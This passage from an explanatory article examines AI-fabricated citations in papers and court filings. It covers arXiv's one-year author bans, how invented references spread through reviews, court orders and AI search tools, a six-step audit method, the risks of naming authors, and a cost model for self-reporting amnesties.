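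Publishers sometimes retract papers because of their citations. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI reports that 23% of its retractions in 2025 involved breaches of citation ethics. Most of these were for manipulating citations, and MDPI gives no separate figure for non-existent references.

### arXiv's penalties

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint site arXiv, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit work with "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. 404 Media reports that such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make further changes. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal.

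Dietterich said that after a ban, authors would have to get their papers through peer review before posting them. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026), under which only some returning authors have to submit peer-reviewed work first, depending on the reason for the ban. He said the restriction typically ends after three such papers.

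arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, but not someone whose name another author added without permission. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, it would leave the main punishment to the collaboration and might also suspend the person who posted the paper.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Readers can report papers that are already online, but banning the author doesn't correct the paper. arXiv would still have to withdraw it or add a note to its public record, and the author would need a way to post a correction during the ban.

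### How errors spread

Other people can repeat a false citation without knowing where it came from. Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references his team found, and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to choose treatments. In *Shahid*, the two invented cases first appeared in a document by the husband's lawyer, then gained a judge's authority when they were included in the order.

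An AI search tool that retrieves the order or the paper may repeat its invented source and link to the document as support. A user who follows the link will find a genuine court order or journal article that cites the source. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

An auditor can trace the effects of a bad record as follows:

1. The auditor writes down the invented title or case name, its number, and a distinctive phrase from the false claim.
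2. A search of the same author's earlier documents shows where the error first appeared.
3. A citation index or citator lists the later documents that cite the bad record.
4. A separate search for the invented source finds documents that copied it without citing the bad record.
5. A reader opens each result and notes whether it relies on the false claim, merely mentions the record or criticises it.
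6. The auditor repeats the search for every document that relies on the claim, until no new ones turn up.

The fourth step can uncover many problem records. A reader of Retraction Watch searched Crossref's reference lists for entries that named both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors, and reported finding more than 300 suspicious articles. One of them, a 2025 materials science paper outside the archive that the *Lancet* audit covered, had at least nine apparently invented references.

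The fifth step prevents false alarms. Another reader noticed that the *Lancet* letter cites one of the affected papers, which nobody had cited before. A citation count would record that as reliance, although the letter cites the paper as an example of the problem.

In *Leiske*, a search for the sentence about *Perconti* would find both versions of the brief, while a program that checked only text in quotation marks would miss the second. Paraphrases are harder to find, and no search will find a private letter of advice. The auditor should first notify those who can still prevent harm, such as a judge with a pending case or the group that wrote a treatment guideline. The auditor should also tell people falsely named as authors of an invented work, as happened to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch.

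### Whether to publish names

Readers need to know which documents are wrong, and naming a brief or a paper usually identifies its author. Names also help courts recognise repeat offenders. But an audit will make some mistakes, and a published accusation is hard to take back.

In the budget for 40,000 briefs, the program correctly flagged about 860 false citations and wrongly flagged 25,500 sound ones. If readers mistakenly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, 255 sound citations would join the list and make up 23% of it. If authors' replies cleared nine in ten of those, the share would fall to about 3%. The court should therefore publish nothing until authors have had a chance to reply.

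The notice can then identify the document and the false citation without describing the author's motives or blaming AI, unless separate evidence supports doing so. Research summaries often don't need names. *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), a legal blog post about *Leiske*, explains the ruling without naming the lawyers. Topaz declined to identify the publishers with the highest fabrication rates because the raw rates don't account for differences in the number and type of papers they publish.

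### Amnesty for people who report themselves

Authors can find their own errors much more cheaply than an auditor can, but they have little reason to report them if nobody else is likely to notice. An author who considers only the cost will come forward if:

c + s < d × P

c is the cost of correcting the document, s is the penalty after a voluntary report, d is the chance that someone else will find the error, and P is the penalty if that happens.

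Suppose correcting a brief costs $1,500, the penalty for a discovered error is $5,000 and the chance of discovery is 20%. Staying silent costs the author an expected $1,000, so the author won't report the error even with a complete amnesty. If the court announces an audit that will catch 63% of false citations, the chance of discovery rises to about 70% and the expected cost of silence to $3,500. The author should then report the error, even if the court charges a penalty of up to $2,000 for reporting it.

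At least one court has treated a voluntary report leniently. When a public defender reported that she had cited cases invented by AI, the North Carolina federal court that reprimanded the government lawyer Rudy Renfer let her file a corrected version. A New York bill on judges' use of fabricated authority would treat inadvertent, immaterial errors differently if the judge promptly corrects them. But a lawyer who comes forward may still risk a penalty. In a patent case in Delaware federal court, a lawyer disclosed that his use of AI had introduced multiple errors into a joint brief. The judge ordered him to explain in writing why the court should not sanction him, and let him address the matter at a hearing in August 2026.

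A permanent amnesty might weaken deterrence, because filers could skip the checks and apologise only if someone complained. A court can avoid most of this problem by offering a single amnesty that lasts a few months before an audit and covers only documents filed before the announcement. To qualify, filers should have to report an error before anyone else raises it, correct every affected document and pay any costs they caused an opponent. The amnesty should not cover lying about the error. The lawyer in *Leiske* would not have qualified, because he wrote to the court only after the defendants had exposed the errors.
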